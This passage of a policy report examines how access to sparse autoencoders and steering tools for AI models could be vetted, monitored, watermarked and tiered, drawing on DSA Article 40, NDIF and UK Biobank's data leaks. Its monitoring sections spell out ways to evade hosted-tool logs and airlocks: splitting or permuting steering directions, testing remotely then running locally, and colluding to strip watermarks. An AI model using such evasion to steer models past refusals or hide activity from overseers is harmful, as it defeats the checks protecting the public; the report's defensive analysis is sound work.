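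Although two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure, the team mostly blames itself for applying too early and treating a legal procedure like a grant application. It now recommends involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start, and accepts that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards.

Article 40 now covers at least one AI service, ChatGPT, which the European Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers can therefore use the Article 40 procedure to request data from OpenAI about systemic risks. The procedure gives them no right to Goodfire's removed features, because Goodfire has no designated service.

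### Who gets turned away

In the screening example, the check rejected 10% of honest applicants overall, but the rate can differ widely between groups. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 honest applicants work at well-funded universities and 200 don't. If the check rejects 5% of the first group and 30% of the second, it rejects 40 people from the first and 60 from the second. The overall rate is still 10%, but honest applicants from outside well-funded universities are six times as likely to be rejected.

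Rules like Article 40's would hurt independent researchers most, because the first criterion excludes them however good their work is. That would be a loss for interpretability, where independent researchers have made many of the public tools. The exclusion is avoidable, since Anthropic's lowest cybersecurity tier accepts individuals.

Students often need someone senior to sponsor their access. NIH, for example, lets doctoral students use dbGaP data only under an approved supervisor. This gives the student guidance and NIH a responsible person to contact, but students can't start a project that doesn't interest their supervisor. A registered tier for students, with the university confirming enrolment, would at least let them use lower-risk material without a sponsor.

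Security and legal requirements favour rich institutions. In Coimisiún na Meán's survey, only 39% of respondents had access to a secure environment for processing sensitive data, and 74% had legal or contractual services. Asked what might stop them from applying, 58% named funding and 33% named a lack of infrastructure and legal resources at their organisation. These figures probably understate the problem for researchers outside academia or the EU, because 82% of respondents worked at academic institutions and 73% were based in the EU.

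Coimisiún na Meán assesses documents only in English or Irish, so a researcher whose employment contract is in Romanian needs a translation before anyone can consider the project. A developer could offer employers a standard form to sign, in several languages, and a hosted environment for researchers whose institutions can't provide one.

A critic who wants to show that a developer's filter failed might reasonably worry about asking that developer for the evidence. In the same survey, 43% of respondents were concerned about legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying large platforms. It can also be hard to tell critics and hostile applicants apart from their applications, since both may want to make the model behave badly.

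### Who should make the decision

Developers, universities, public bodies and independent panels could all approve applicants. The table compares their incentives and procedures.

| Approver | Conflict of interest | Time allowed | Reasons and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | May avoid critics; takes the blame for misuse | Anthropic aims for two days or two weeks in its lower cybersecurity tiers | Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days |
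| University | Wants its staff to win grants and publish | Depends on the university | Depends on the university; no help to outsiders |
| Public body | Officials may fear blame for approving someone hostile | 80 working days under Article 40, with extensions | Must give reasons; Ireland offers an independent review |
| Independent panel | Members may have ties to the developer or applicant | Depends on its rules | Depends on its rules |

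A developer knows its own tool best and can act quickly, but platforms' decisions about researcher access have varied widely. Under Article 40's separate procedure for public data, researchers apply directly to the platform. Bruns reports that X rejected about three-quarters of these applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters, and that some platforms ask applicants for much more than the law requires. The two companies may have received applications of different quality, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a researcher's chances depend heavily on which company decides.

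Of the 27 researchers in Coimisiún na Meán's survey who had applied to platforms' own access programmes, two received all the data they asked for, 16 received some and nine received none. These results show why researchers wanted someone other than the platform to decide, though they don't prove that the platforms were unfair, because some applicants may have asked for more data than they should have received.

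A university is well placed to confirm that a person works there and can store a file safely. It usually knows much less about whether a particular set of features is dangerous. The university could therefore check employment and storage while the developer assesses the danger, but the developer would still be judging its critics' projects.

A public body has less to gain from shutting out a developer's critics, but it may be too slow. A researcher who waited 16 weeks for permission could end up studying an obsolete model. A new authority would also be expensive for the few requests a file like Goodfire's is likely to attract.

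An independent panel could be smaller and faster. The EU regulation lets coordinators consult outside experts, who must declare that they have no financial or personal ties to the platform or the applicants and no interest in the outcome. Interpretability is a small field, and rules this strict would exclude many of the people who understand the tools, because they often study their own employer's models. A panel would probably have to accept members with industry ties, publish those ties, and bar members from cases involving their own employer or its close competitors.

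Whoever decides on an application should give reasons. Goanta and Iamnitchi learned which criteria they had failed, so they know what to fix if they apply again. Detailed reasons can also help a hostile applicant improve a false application. That risk is small when the problem is a missing document or a vague security plan. When a reviewer suspects someone of lying, it may be safer to give the applicant a general reason and give the full one to whoever hears the appeal.

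Under Ireland's *Broadcasting Act 2009*, as amended in 2024, a rejected researcher has 14 days to request a review. The regulator must then appoint an independent reviewer, who can recommend that it keep or reconsider the decision but can't grant access. The reviewer must give the researcher reasons. Platforms have stronger options, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*. They can seek changes to a request, seek mediation, or challenge the request under Irish law.

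Appeals are most valuable when most rejected applicants are honest, but they also let in some hostile people. In the screening example, suppose all 104 rejected applicants appeal, and the reviewer reverses half of the honest rejections and a quarter of the hostile ones. Another 50 honest researchers get access, and the number of hostile users rises from one to two. This would often be worthwhile for a hosted tool, because the provider can still cut off the extra hostile user. It might not be for a downloadable file, so reviewers should be able to offer hosted access instead to applicants they are unsure about.

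## Can misuse be detected after access is granted?

Even careful vetting lets some hostile people through, and honest researchers sometimes lose files or share their passwords. A downloaded sparse autoencoder (SAE) runs on the user's own computer and sends nothing back to the developer, who learns of misuse only if the user confesses, someone else reports it or the results become public. If the tool runs on a host's servers, the host can record every request made there, but anyone with an open-weight model can also run it on their own computer, where the host can't monitor them.

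### What a host could record

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that runs large open-weight models for people who lack the hardware. Unlike an ordinary chatbot interface, it lets them read and change the model's activations. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how a researcher writes an experiment in Python with a free library called NNsight. The library converts the code into a graph listing each operation and where in the model it applies, then sends the graph to NDIF as a text file. NDIF already has the model loaded and can serve many researchers from the same copy. It carries out the operations while the model runs and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

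In one example, a researcher prompts Llama 3.1 8B with "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in layer 16 to 10. The model then produces "lie" instead of "truth".

The host therefore receives the whole experiment in a form it could store and rerun. A service like this could log the following details, though each entry would be incomplete.

| Entry | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User | A researcher's account | A colleague who borrowed the login |
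| Model | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 | The same model on the user's own computer |
| Feature | Number 6159 in the host's SAE | A direction that the user uploaded as plain numbers |
| Intervention | Add the direction at strength 0.5 | A change split into many small steps |
| Output | The text or activations returned | What the user does with them later |

Some of these gaps are fixable. If a user uploads an unlabelled direction v, the host can compare it with each direction d in its SAE by calculating

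cos = (v · d) / (‖v‖ ‖d‖)

The host can compare a direction that a user adds with each direction on its list by computing their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two point the same way and close to 0 if they are unrelated. A user could avoid a match by splitting the direction into a hundred pieces and adding them one at a time. If each piece held a different hundredth of the direction's squared length, its similarity to the full direction would be only 0.1. The host could still catch this by comparing the total change in the activation, h' − h, with its list.

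The user's purpose is harder to establish, because safety researchers and misusers may amplify the same features. The host has to compare the features in the log with the project it approved. Unexpected features would be a reason to ask the user questions, but they wouldn't prove misuse, since research often changes direction.

Someone also has to review the alerts. If 500 researchers each run 20 experiments a day and the monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of them, there would be 100 false alarms a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take about 17 hours, which is a full day's work for at least two people.

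### When the user also has the weights

NNsight can run the same experiment on NDIF or on the researcher's own computer. The researcher sends it to NDIF by adding "remote=True" to the code. Without that instruction, the experiment runs locally and NDIF has no record of it. A misuser could therefore develop a method on NDIF with harmless prompts and then run it locally with harmful ones, leaving only a brief period of light use in NDIF's log.

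Copying a feature can also look like legitimate research. By the earlier calculation, exact scores for about 4,100 tokens are enough to reconstruct a feature's encoder row in Qwen3-8B. That is only a few pages of text, which any researcher might submit in an afternoon.

Monitoring works better for models that few people can run themselves. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes and needs several expensive chips. Anyone can download it, but most people could only steer it through a hosting service, whose logs would cover much of what they did. The logs wouldn't cover companies or governments with their own chips, or people who misused a smaller model on their own computers.

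### Secure research environments and UK Biobank

Health researchers often work in secure research environments, where they log in to the provider's computers to analyse records but can't take the data away. They can take out results, such as a table of averages, after a checkpoint called an airlock has inspected the files. Many providers follow the Five Safes, a framework that covers data, projects, people, setting and outputs. According to Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026), new British government guidance on genomic data also uses this framework.

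UK Biobank, a charity that holds genetic and health data on 500,000 British volunteers, moved to a hosted platform before it had an airlock. From 2012, it let approved researchers download records without names or addresses. It opened the platform to all of them in 2021 and made it the default in mid-2024. According to an investigation published by UK Biobank (2026), the platform blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank supplied but allowed researchers to download files they had made themselves, because they needed to publish their results. The platform didn't check whether those files contained participants' records, so a user could alter a copy of the data and download it as a "result".

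On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff searched more than 160 listings and found three that appeared to offer participants' records. One described data on all 500,000 people. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data.

The leak happened despite hosting, and monitoring didn't detect it. The company that ran the platform checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened. UK Biobank's searches for exposed data online missed the listings. The investigation's independent risk expert thought UK Biobank might never have found out without the tip-off. UK Biobank has since obtained logs going back to mid-2024, but they may be incomplete.

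UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April. It was already planning an automated airlock, partly because it had agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 to keep family doctors' records off the platform until one was in place. UK Biobank estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. The investigation's summary gives early 2027 as the expected date for the automated version, while an annex gives April to June.

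Some honest researchers reported that the closure had made them miss thesis deadlines or put those deadlines at risk. In *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), planned to reopen the platform in stages from September, at first without downloads of results and then with a manual check that had limited capacity. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reported in *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) that by 22 October an outside security firm had confirmed that the platform met its requirements. The platform had by then been closed for six months, and UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control health data.

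An airlock for a hosted SAE would need to stop hidden directions from leaving, and checking for exact matches wouldn't be enough. In the toy model, the hidden direction was (0, 0.6, 0.8), and a user could extract (0, −1.8, −2.4), which points exactly the opposite way and has a cosine of −1. Comparing cosines could catch that vector, but moving its last number to the front gives (−2.4, 0, −1.8), which has a cosine of only −0.48. With 4,096 numbers in a random order, the cosine would usually be close to zero, and the user could restore the order after export. A safer airlock would limit the kind and amount of output, for example by releasing tables of averages but no long lists of numbers. Because this would block researchers who need to publish a steering vector, a person would have to review those requests.

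### Copies that are already out

The new platform didn't affect data that researchers had already downloaded. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download before the 2024 change, and about 700 had failed to confirm that they deleted the data after their contracts ended. UK Biobank's contract allows it to audit them, and the investigation recommended that it start doing so. An auditor can inspect the storage an institution discloses but can't prove that no other copy exists.

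Researchers have also posted records online by accident. Journals often ask them to publish their code, and some uploaded the data along with it. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes a Guardian investigation from March 2026, which found dozens of exposures. One file held hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people. With a volunteer's permission, a reporter found the volunteer's record using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

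In *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub*, a privacy researcher posting as Cynddl counted 110 legal notices asking the code-sharing site GitHub to remove UK Biobank data. The notices covered 197 collections of code by 170 developers. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said the data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year. His figure is larger partly because one notice can cover several collections.

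Interpretability researchers also publish code, and a folder of code could easily include a restricted SAE or a few of its directions. Suppose a developer sends a file to 500 approved users, each with an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it. By the formula used earlier for the LLaMA leak, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

The 0.1% is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If 0.1% is each user's risk per year and all 500 users keep the file for five years, the chance of a leak rises to about 92%. To keep the total risk below 5% with 500 users, each user's risk would have to be at most about one in 10,000 over the whole period.

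UK Biobank's experience suggests that 0.1% may be optimistic. *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* (Rocher and Morley, 2026) reports that more than 22,000 researchers have used its data. If the 170 developers in Cynddl's count were all among them, about 0.8% of users posted something that led to a legal notice. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak among 500 users would be 98%. The comparison is rough because some of the developers may have copied other people's code, many users never downloaded any data, and the figure leaves out leaks that UK Biobank didn't notice.

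Users also aren't fully independent. If ten people share a badly secured laboratory server, one break-in may expose all their copies. For a given risk per person, such clustering makes at least one leak less likely than the formula suggests. But a shared bad habit raises everyone's risk. If a popular code template uploads every file in a folder, for example, 0.1% could be far too low.

### What a marked copy can prove

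A developer can prepare for a leak by giving each recipient a slightly different file, so that a leaked copy can be matched to its recipient. UK Biobank does something similar by giving each project its own ID numbers for participants, which helped staff link even a screenshot to a project.

A developer can hide an identifying mark in several parts of an SAE. If the SAE turns negative scores into zeros, the developer can double a feature's encoder row and offset and halve its decoder direction. The feature's score doubles, but its contribution to the reconstruction stays the same. Doing this to a different set of features in each copy would give every recipient a unique file that reconstructs activations identically. However, the recipient can easily remove this mark by rescaling all the decoder directions to the same length. Tiny random changes to the directions would be harder to remove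 but would make the tool very slightly less accurate.

Suppose the developer marks each recipient's file by nudging 20 features, each in one of two ways. This gives 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns, which is plenty for 500 recipients. But if two recipients compare their files, they will find about ten differences and can scramble those marks. The ten they share will survive. Each of the other recipients has a 1 in 1,024 chance of having the same ten, so there is a nearly 40% chance that the leaked file also matches at least one innocent person. With 200 marks, about 100 would survive, and an accidental match would be practically impossible.

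A good match shows which copy leaked but not who leaked it. In two of the Xianyu cases, the lead researchers said that someone outside the approved project had used a registered colleague's login. In the remaining case, a screenshot matched a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset that UK Biobank later examined matched a project at a Shanghai hospital, and UK Biobank has no clear explanation for the discrepancy. It banned the Beijing hospital and a partner institution from further access, but may reconsider after the investigation. UK Biobank relied on the institutions' own accounts, which it couldn't independently verify.

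The developer's staff hold every marked copy, so a leak from inside the company could look like a recipient's fault. A recipient accused of leaking should therefore be able to ask who else had their copy.

Marks are much less useful for material made from the file. A single steering vector carries at most one mark, which would match about half the recipients. A new SAE trained on the same model carries none, so finding no mark doesn't rule out misuse by a recipient.

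### Auditing the provider

Monitoring users would not reveal mistakes made by providers. In March 2026, before the Xianyu listings came to light, the privacy campaign group medConfidential pointed out in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that the platform seemed to have no output checks and had not been independently assessed. NIH has had similar trouble with dbGaP, where providers and data submitters caused about half of the early violations. An inactive software filter once let restricted human DNA sequences into an open database, and NIH staff more than once swapped the permitted uses of two datasets. One of dbGaP's own audits found restricted health data in archives meant only for unrestricted material.

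Outsiders can ask awkward questions more easily than insiders. UK Biobank's investigation reported the charity's failures frankly, but its chair also chaired the charity's audit committee, and its secretary was the charity's general counsel, who was also interviewed for it. The independent expert's comments partly made up for this lack of independence. A developer that hosts a restricted SAE should have an outsider check who can open the logs, whether revoked accounts stop working, and whether the airlock catches test files.

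The filter also needs an audit. McGrath and colleagues gave only overall removal rates for Goodfire's filter, without counts for each category or an estimate of its errors. To fill these gaps, a developer would need to publish its criteria for harmful features and the number it removed in each category, with dead features counted separately. Outside reviewers would then check random samples of both the removed and the kept features.

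In a hypothetical SAE with 65,000 features, the developer deletes 5,000 because they are dead and 2,000 because it considers them harmful. Reporting that 7,000 features, or 11%, were deleted would be misleading, since the harm filter removed only 3.3% of the 60,000 working features. Reviewers then examine 400 features from each group.

| | Removed as harmful | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 2,000 | 58,000 |
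| Sample | 400 | 400 |
| Mistakes in the sample | 80 harmless features | 4 harmful features |
| Estimated mistakes in the group | 400 | 580 |

Four mistakes in 400 is an error rate of only 1%, but the kept group is so large that this means about 580 harmful features are still in the public file. The filter removed about 1,600 of an estimated 2,180 harmful features, so it missed more than a quarter of them. It also deleted about 400 harmless features that researchers could have used.

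The estimate of 580 is imprecise because it comes from only four cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 160 to 1,500. Even if the reviewers had found no harmful features in the sample, the usual approximation for the upper limit, 3/n, would give 0.75%, or 435 features. To make a stronger claim, a developer needs a larger sample. It could also ask reviewers to examine the kept features whose directions are closest to the removed ones, where near-duplicates are most likely. It should report those results separately, because a targeted search would exaggerate the error rate for the whole file.

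The reviewers should choose the samples themselves and not rely on the labels, which are often wrong. They could read the example texts, then turn up each feature on a fixed set of prompts and see what the model writes. Two people should judge each feature independently and publish how often they disagree, since a high rate would mean the criteria are too vague. This requires access to the unfiltered SAE, but the reviewers can work on the developer's computers and publish only the counts.

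### What logs reveal about researchers

A detailed log also holds researchers' unpublished ideas. If NDIF or a similar service kept every graph it received, its staff could see what people were testing months before a paper came out. The problem is worse when the host is the developer, because it could learn that a critic had found a flaw in its filter, or read a competitor's new method. Researchers who fear this may avoid the host and work on their own copy of the model, which makes the log less useful.

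Monitoring can extend beyond the platform. Since 30 April 2026, UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* has required researchers to run its audit tool on new code before posting it on GitHub. They also had to register every public code account they hold. The scan seems a proportionate response to the many accidental leaks. Registration helps UK Biobank trace a leak quickly, but researchers who publish code under a pseudonym have to reveal that pseudonym.

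A host can monitor researchers less intrusively by keeping two kinds of record. A short log would list the user, the model, the feature numbers, the time and the amount of output. The full experiment, with its prompts and code, would go into an encrypted store that staff could open only after an alert, and only if an outside organisation holding a second key agreed. The host would tell researchers about the system before they signed up, tell them afterwards if anyone had read their work, and publish how many times this happened.

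Deleting the full records quickly would protect researchers further, but it could destroy evidence. UK Biobank needed logs that went back almost two years, and a 90-day limit would have left it with very little. One compromise is to delete the experiment and keep a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. If a suspicious script later appeared online, the host could check whether the identical script had run on its computers, without having kept a readable copy. Changing a single character would produce a different hash, though, so this would only catch users who hadn't altered the script.

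## What would a tiered regime for these tools look like?

The closest existing proposals set access tiers for AI models or biological data, and none has a tier for interpretability artefacts. They mostly assign tiers by how dangerous the model or data is. For a tool made from a public model, it makes more sense to assign tiers by how much danger the tool adds, so a developer can't simply copy the existing ones.

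### Four existing proposals

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes tiers for publishing model weights. Toh and Jain sort whole AI systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets five "biosecurity data levels" for newly created pathogen data. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets four risk levels for AI tools trained on biological data.

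| Proposal | What has tiers | Who assigns them | Evidence | Interpretability artefacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | Openness of model weights | Developers, using thresholds from government AI safety institutes | Tests against specific threats | Mentioned only as research to fund |
| Toh and Jain | AI systems | An independent evaluation body | Capability, autonomy, field of use, declared purpose and demonstrated safety | Not mentioned |
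| Bloomfield and colleagues | New pathogen data | Researchers, then a committee, under a national board's rules | What an AI model could learn from the data | Not mentioned |
| Carter and Butchello | Code, training data and weights | Developers, ideally with biosecurity experts | Misuse scenarios and risk factors | No category for them |

Özcan and colleagues would leave most models open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, and others might use it in a sandbox that hides the weights. They point to dbGaP and UK Biobank as examples of verified access, though UK Biobank's data later appeared for sale online.

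Toh and Jain score a system from 1 to 3 on capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and use and safety (S). The highest score decides the tier:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A biological design model that scored 2, 1, 3 and 2 would be in tier 3, where nobody can download the weights. This rule makes sense while one authority controls access to the system. But it would also put the whole SAE of an already public model in tier 3, even if anyone could find the same features by another method.

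Bloomfield and colleagues place most biological data at level 0, which has no restrictions, and place data that could teach a model what makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form at level 4. Controls increase from logs and managed access at level 1 to advance screening of users at level 4, and the top two levels require a secure research environment. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. A committee would then check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body.

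They criticise US dual-use policy for making scientists judge what is "reasonably anticipated", yet define their own levels with the same phrase. They see the levels as a first draft, and want the board to replace them with objective rules that name virus families and amounts of data. They also admit the levels would need revision if models can learn dangerous properties from ordinary genetic sequences alone, as some models that predict viral fitness already seem to do.

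Carter and Butchello relax the checks by one level if users get hosted access instead of a copy of the model. At level 3, for example, someone who wants the full model must explain why they need it, while an API user only has to be identifiable and legitimate. The lighter checks are justified only if the host can see what users do, and it often can't when the weights are public.

Little of this has been tried in practice. *BioTIER* (2026) presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests. It also recommends different access for different content, but reports that nobody has systematically deployed user verification for AI biosecurity. CEPI, which funds vaccines against epidemics, plans tiered access to its own data and AI tools. NTI plans to define its risk tiers more clearly and help build a demonstration platform.

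### An illustrative scheme

The following scheme is an untested illustration. It borrows deadlines and outside review from the proposals above but bases access on marginal risk.

The developer starts by recording whether the artefact only describes the model or can also change its behaviour. The developer then tests the model with its refusals removed, to see whether it could help someone cause serious harm. If it couldn't, a steering tool has little to unlock, and the artefact can normally be open. Otherwise, the developer answers three questions:

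- Would withholding the artefact cost a misuser much more time, money or skill than using the best substitute?
- Do researchers need it, and would part of it be enough?
- Would a server see most of the use, and could it return useful results without giving the artefact away?

| Answers | Access | Next review |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding adds little cost | Open, with warnings over disturbing text | Only if someone finds a problem |
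| Withholding adds some cost, and the possible harm is limited | Registered | 12 months |
| Withholding adds a large cost, and researchers need a copy or a server would see little of the use | Approved | 6 months |
| Withholding adds a large cost, and a server would see most of the use and can keep the artefact hidden | Hosted only | 6 months |

If no researcher needs the material, the developer can keep it private until someone asks. Registration does little to stop misuse, but it gives the developer a list of people to contact if private data turns up in the file. NIH used such a list for its recall.

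An outside reviewer would have to agree to any restriction stricter than registration, because a developer may want to hide a tool for commercial reasons. The developer could provisionally restrict an artefact for up to 90 days while testing it. Toh and Jain similarly suggest placing a system one tier higher until its developer supplies the missing evidence, but they set no time limit.

A restriction would end at its review date unless the developer published a reason for renewing it. If the developer missed the date, the outside reviewer would decide within 30 days whether to release the file. Release wouldn't be automatic because it couldn't be undone.

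Events that would trigger an early review include the appearance of a public substitute, a trial that found little advantage for misusers, and an emergency in which defenders need the tool. Bloomfield and colleagues want governments to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing could save lives. Fixed review dates would help avoid another delay like the one at NIH, which took ten years to reopen access to its allele frequencies.

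A host could also add decoys, which Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data. A decoy in an SAE might be a meaningless direction with a dangerous-sounding label, and a request to amplify it would alert the host. But safety researchers also look for features with such labels, so decoys would waste their time and cause many false alarms.

### Case one: graphic features in a small chat model

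Withholding features for violent and sexual text in an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, similar to those Goodfire removed, would hardly slow down someone trying to misuse the model. With its refusals removed, the model can write repulsive stories but probably can't help anyone cause a catastrophe, and people can already get the same stories through prompts, fine-tuning or other people's SAEs.

Researchers need the features, for example to build toxicity classifiers. The model runs on a gaming graphics card, so little of the use would pass through a server.

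The scheme makes the features open. The developer would put the example texts behind a warning, replace any that contain private information and delete any that are illegal to publish. If the examples came from customers' private chats, the developer could leave them all out and still publish the directions and labels.

### Case two: a full suite for a strong general model

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a 400-billion-parameter model and has trained an SAE for each of its 80 layers. Tests show that the model could help with serious cyberattacks once its refusals are removed. Retraining all 80 SAEs would be very expensive for outsiders, and researchers who study how concepts develop across layers need the full set.

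The developer should first decide whether to publish the weights. If it decides to publish them, it can offer the suite to selected testers on its own servers and run the trial described earlier, which compares the suite with the best substitute. If 10% of participants complete a harmless stand-in task with the substitute and 11% with the suite, the suite adds little and should be open. If 30% complete it with the suite, the developer has reason to restrict the suite.

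Filtering the suite would be unreliable. Suppose a filter has a 99% chance of removing a dangerous concept from any one layer, and that mistakes in different layers are independent. The chance that the concept survives in at least one of the 80 layers is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55%

A misuser often needs only one of them. The developer could instead publish one layer after a careful check and keep the rest hosted.

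Hosting would be fairly useful, because most people would have to steer a model this large on someone else's computers. The restriction would still need a review every six months. If another developer published a complete suite for an equally capable open model, this suite could probably become public too.

### Case three: pathogen-related features in an open biological model

A biological foundation model predicts DNA or protein sequences. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) explains that these models can't recognize a user's intent or refuse a request, so safety depends mostly on outside controls such as tiered access. Steering therefore can't disable refusals in these models. The main worry about an SAE is that it could show where the model represents a dangerous property.

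Developers have already published SAEs for such models. Goodfire and the Arc Institute released one for Evo 2, an open DNA model. Biohub's *ESMC SAE Overview* describes SAEs for every layer of three protein models. Biohub published the code and SAE weights after its safety team assessed the risks, but it restricts keywords and sequences that match controlled pathogens and toxins on its free hosted platform. Making the hosted version stricter than the download is reasonable if the platform attracts less skilled users.

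In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) tested whether Evo 2 represents antibiotic resistance, which could help health officials monitor resistant bacteria. They took stretches of bacterial DNA from public collections, half of them containing a resistance gene, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. When they compared a random stretch containing a resistance gene with a random one that didn't, the probe scored the first higher 88.8% of the time. A version that gave more weight to informative parts of the sequence did so 97.7% of the time.

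Some features in the published SAE also responded to resistance genes, but less consistently. The probes had an advantage in this comparison, because Guntoro and colleagues trained them on this kind of data and used the SAE as it was. Even so, someone looking for a property that is well documented in public databases doesn't seem to need an SAE. Withholding the feature would make their search only slightly harder.

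Evo 2's developers also tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by excluding viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals, plants and fungi) from its training data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the model then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses, but that further training on such viruses improved its performance. Scale AI probed the 7-billion-parameter version and found signals relevant to malicious tasks that were about as strong as those in unfiltered models. The model's predictions of how mutations affect a virus had a correlation of only about 0.2 with the real effects, too weak for reliable misuse. An SAE can't make these predictions accurate, but a better model might, so the assessment needs to be repeated for each new model.

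The tier could depend on the data someone would need to find a feature without the SAE. If public databases are enough, the feature should be open. If a developer could identify it only with restricted laboratory data, such as data at the top two biosecurity levels, publishing the label would reveal part of what the restriction protects. Access to that feature should require approval, or the feature should stay in a secure environment that returns only checked results. Monitoring a server would miss much of the use, since people can run a 7-billion-parameter model at home.

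Carter and Butchello would reach a different result. Their example of level 2 is a broad biological model without experimental validation. At that level, anyone could use a hosted version, but only identifiable, legitimate users could have a copy. They would consider a higher level if laboratory tests had confirmed a model's designs. Guntoro and colleagues cite an experiment in which models closely related to Evo 2 designed viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. A reviewer could therefore argue for level 3. But Evo 2's weights are public, so either level would restrict the SAE more than the model itself.

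Guntoro and colleagues withheld their code and data because of dual-use concerns, but offer access to "appropriate individuals" after a review. Their paper names the model, the layer and the public datasets, and explains the training, so a competent researcher could probably repeat the work. Under this scheme, they would have to say what the restriction prevents and when they will reconsider it.

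### Alternatives to restricting access

Several simpler measures could replace some of these tiers. Content warnings are enough for graphic text, but they don't prevent deliberate misuse. Hiding only the labels offers little protection because software can write new ones, apparently even for protein models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that a group of GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 features in one of Biohub's SAEs and sorted them into categories such as binding sites and structural patterns. Some descriptions may be wrong, but they would still give a misuser a starting point.

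A delay with a fixed end date is often better than an indefinite restriction. It gives the developer time to test the file, gives defenders a head start, and lets researchers know when they will get access. A fixed delay is a poor choice for material that will stay dangerous, because the material is released on that date whether or not anyone has found a defence.

Licence terms are useful mainly when the developer knows who has the file. Carter and Butchello suggest that licences for level 2 tools should allow sharing only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and that licences for higher levels should forbid sharing. For riskier tools, they suggest a signed agreement rather than a checkbox. Özcan and colleagues are more doubtful about licences, because Chinese researchers reportedly used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes despite an explicit ban.

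Governments could also place duties on the companies that distribute and run models. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal, argues that model repositories, hosting platforms and inference providers (companies that run models for customers) share responsibility for misuse. It suggests that inference providers should check customers who run models without safeguards on a large scale. Inference providers could meet such duties more easily than repositories, at least for models too large to run at home. Casper and colleagues report that platforms like Hugging Face already struggle to identify models that break their rules, and an 8-kilobyte steering vector would be even easier to miss.

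All of these measures are weaker than deciding before the weights are public, when the developer can still change the model, delay it or keep it hosted. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for 16 popular open-weight models and found no mention of staged deployment for safety, though some developers may have used it without saying so. Z.AI's later release of GLM-5.3 shows that staged deployment is possible.

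Developers can also filter the training data. In one project that Casper and colleagues describe, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. A third option is to publish most of a model and keep a few layers on the developer's server. Attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part of a small model, and nobody knows how well the method would protect a large one.

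### Whether the law covers these tools

AI laws mostly regulate models and services, and a downloadable SAE isn't clearly either. It is therefore uncertain how far US, EU or Chinese rules apply to one.

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model partly by its ability to do many different tasks competently, which an SAE can't do by itself. The Act also presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the earlier estimate, training all of Gemma Scope 2 took about 4.8 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/200 of that threshold. An NLA's verbalizer is harder to classify because it is a retrained language model and may keep many of the original model's abilities.

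The Act is more likely to matter to the developer of the underlying model. According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice encourages developers of open models to add safeguards before release, document the model clearly and warn downstream users about risks. If a developer publishes a model with an SAE that makes the model easier to jailbreak, the developer's risk assessment should cover both.

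In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that told federal agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release. The order also called for classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", CTC Sentinel reports. An SAE has no hacking ability of its own, so agencies would probably consider one only when reviewing a model. Federal dual-use research policy could apply in the third case, but it does not cover most purely computational work.

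China's 2023 rules for generative AI services apply to both open and closed models and focus on content, intellectual property and users' rights. A public Chinese website that let visitors steer a chatbot would probably have to follow the content rules, because it would produce text for the public. The rules fit a file of feature directions less well, since the file produces no text until someone connects it to a model. Özcan and colleagues completed their survey of EU and Chinese rules in July 2025, so a developer would need to check for later changes, including export controls on anything it shares selectively.

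### Running costs and who would pay

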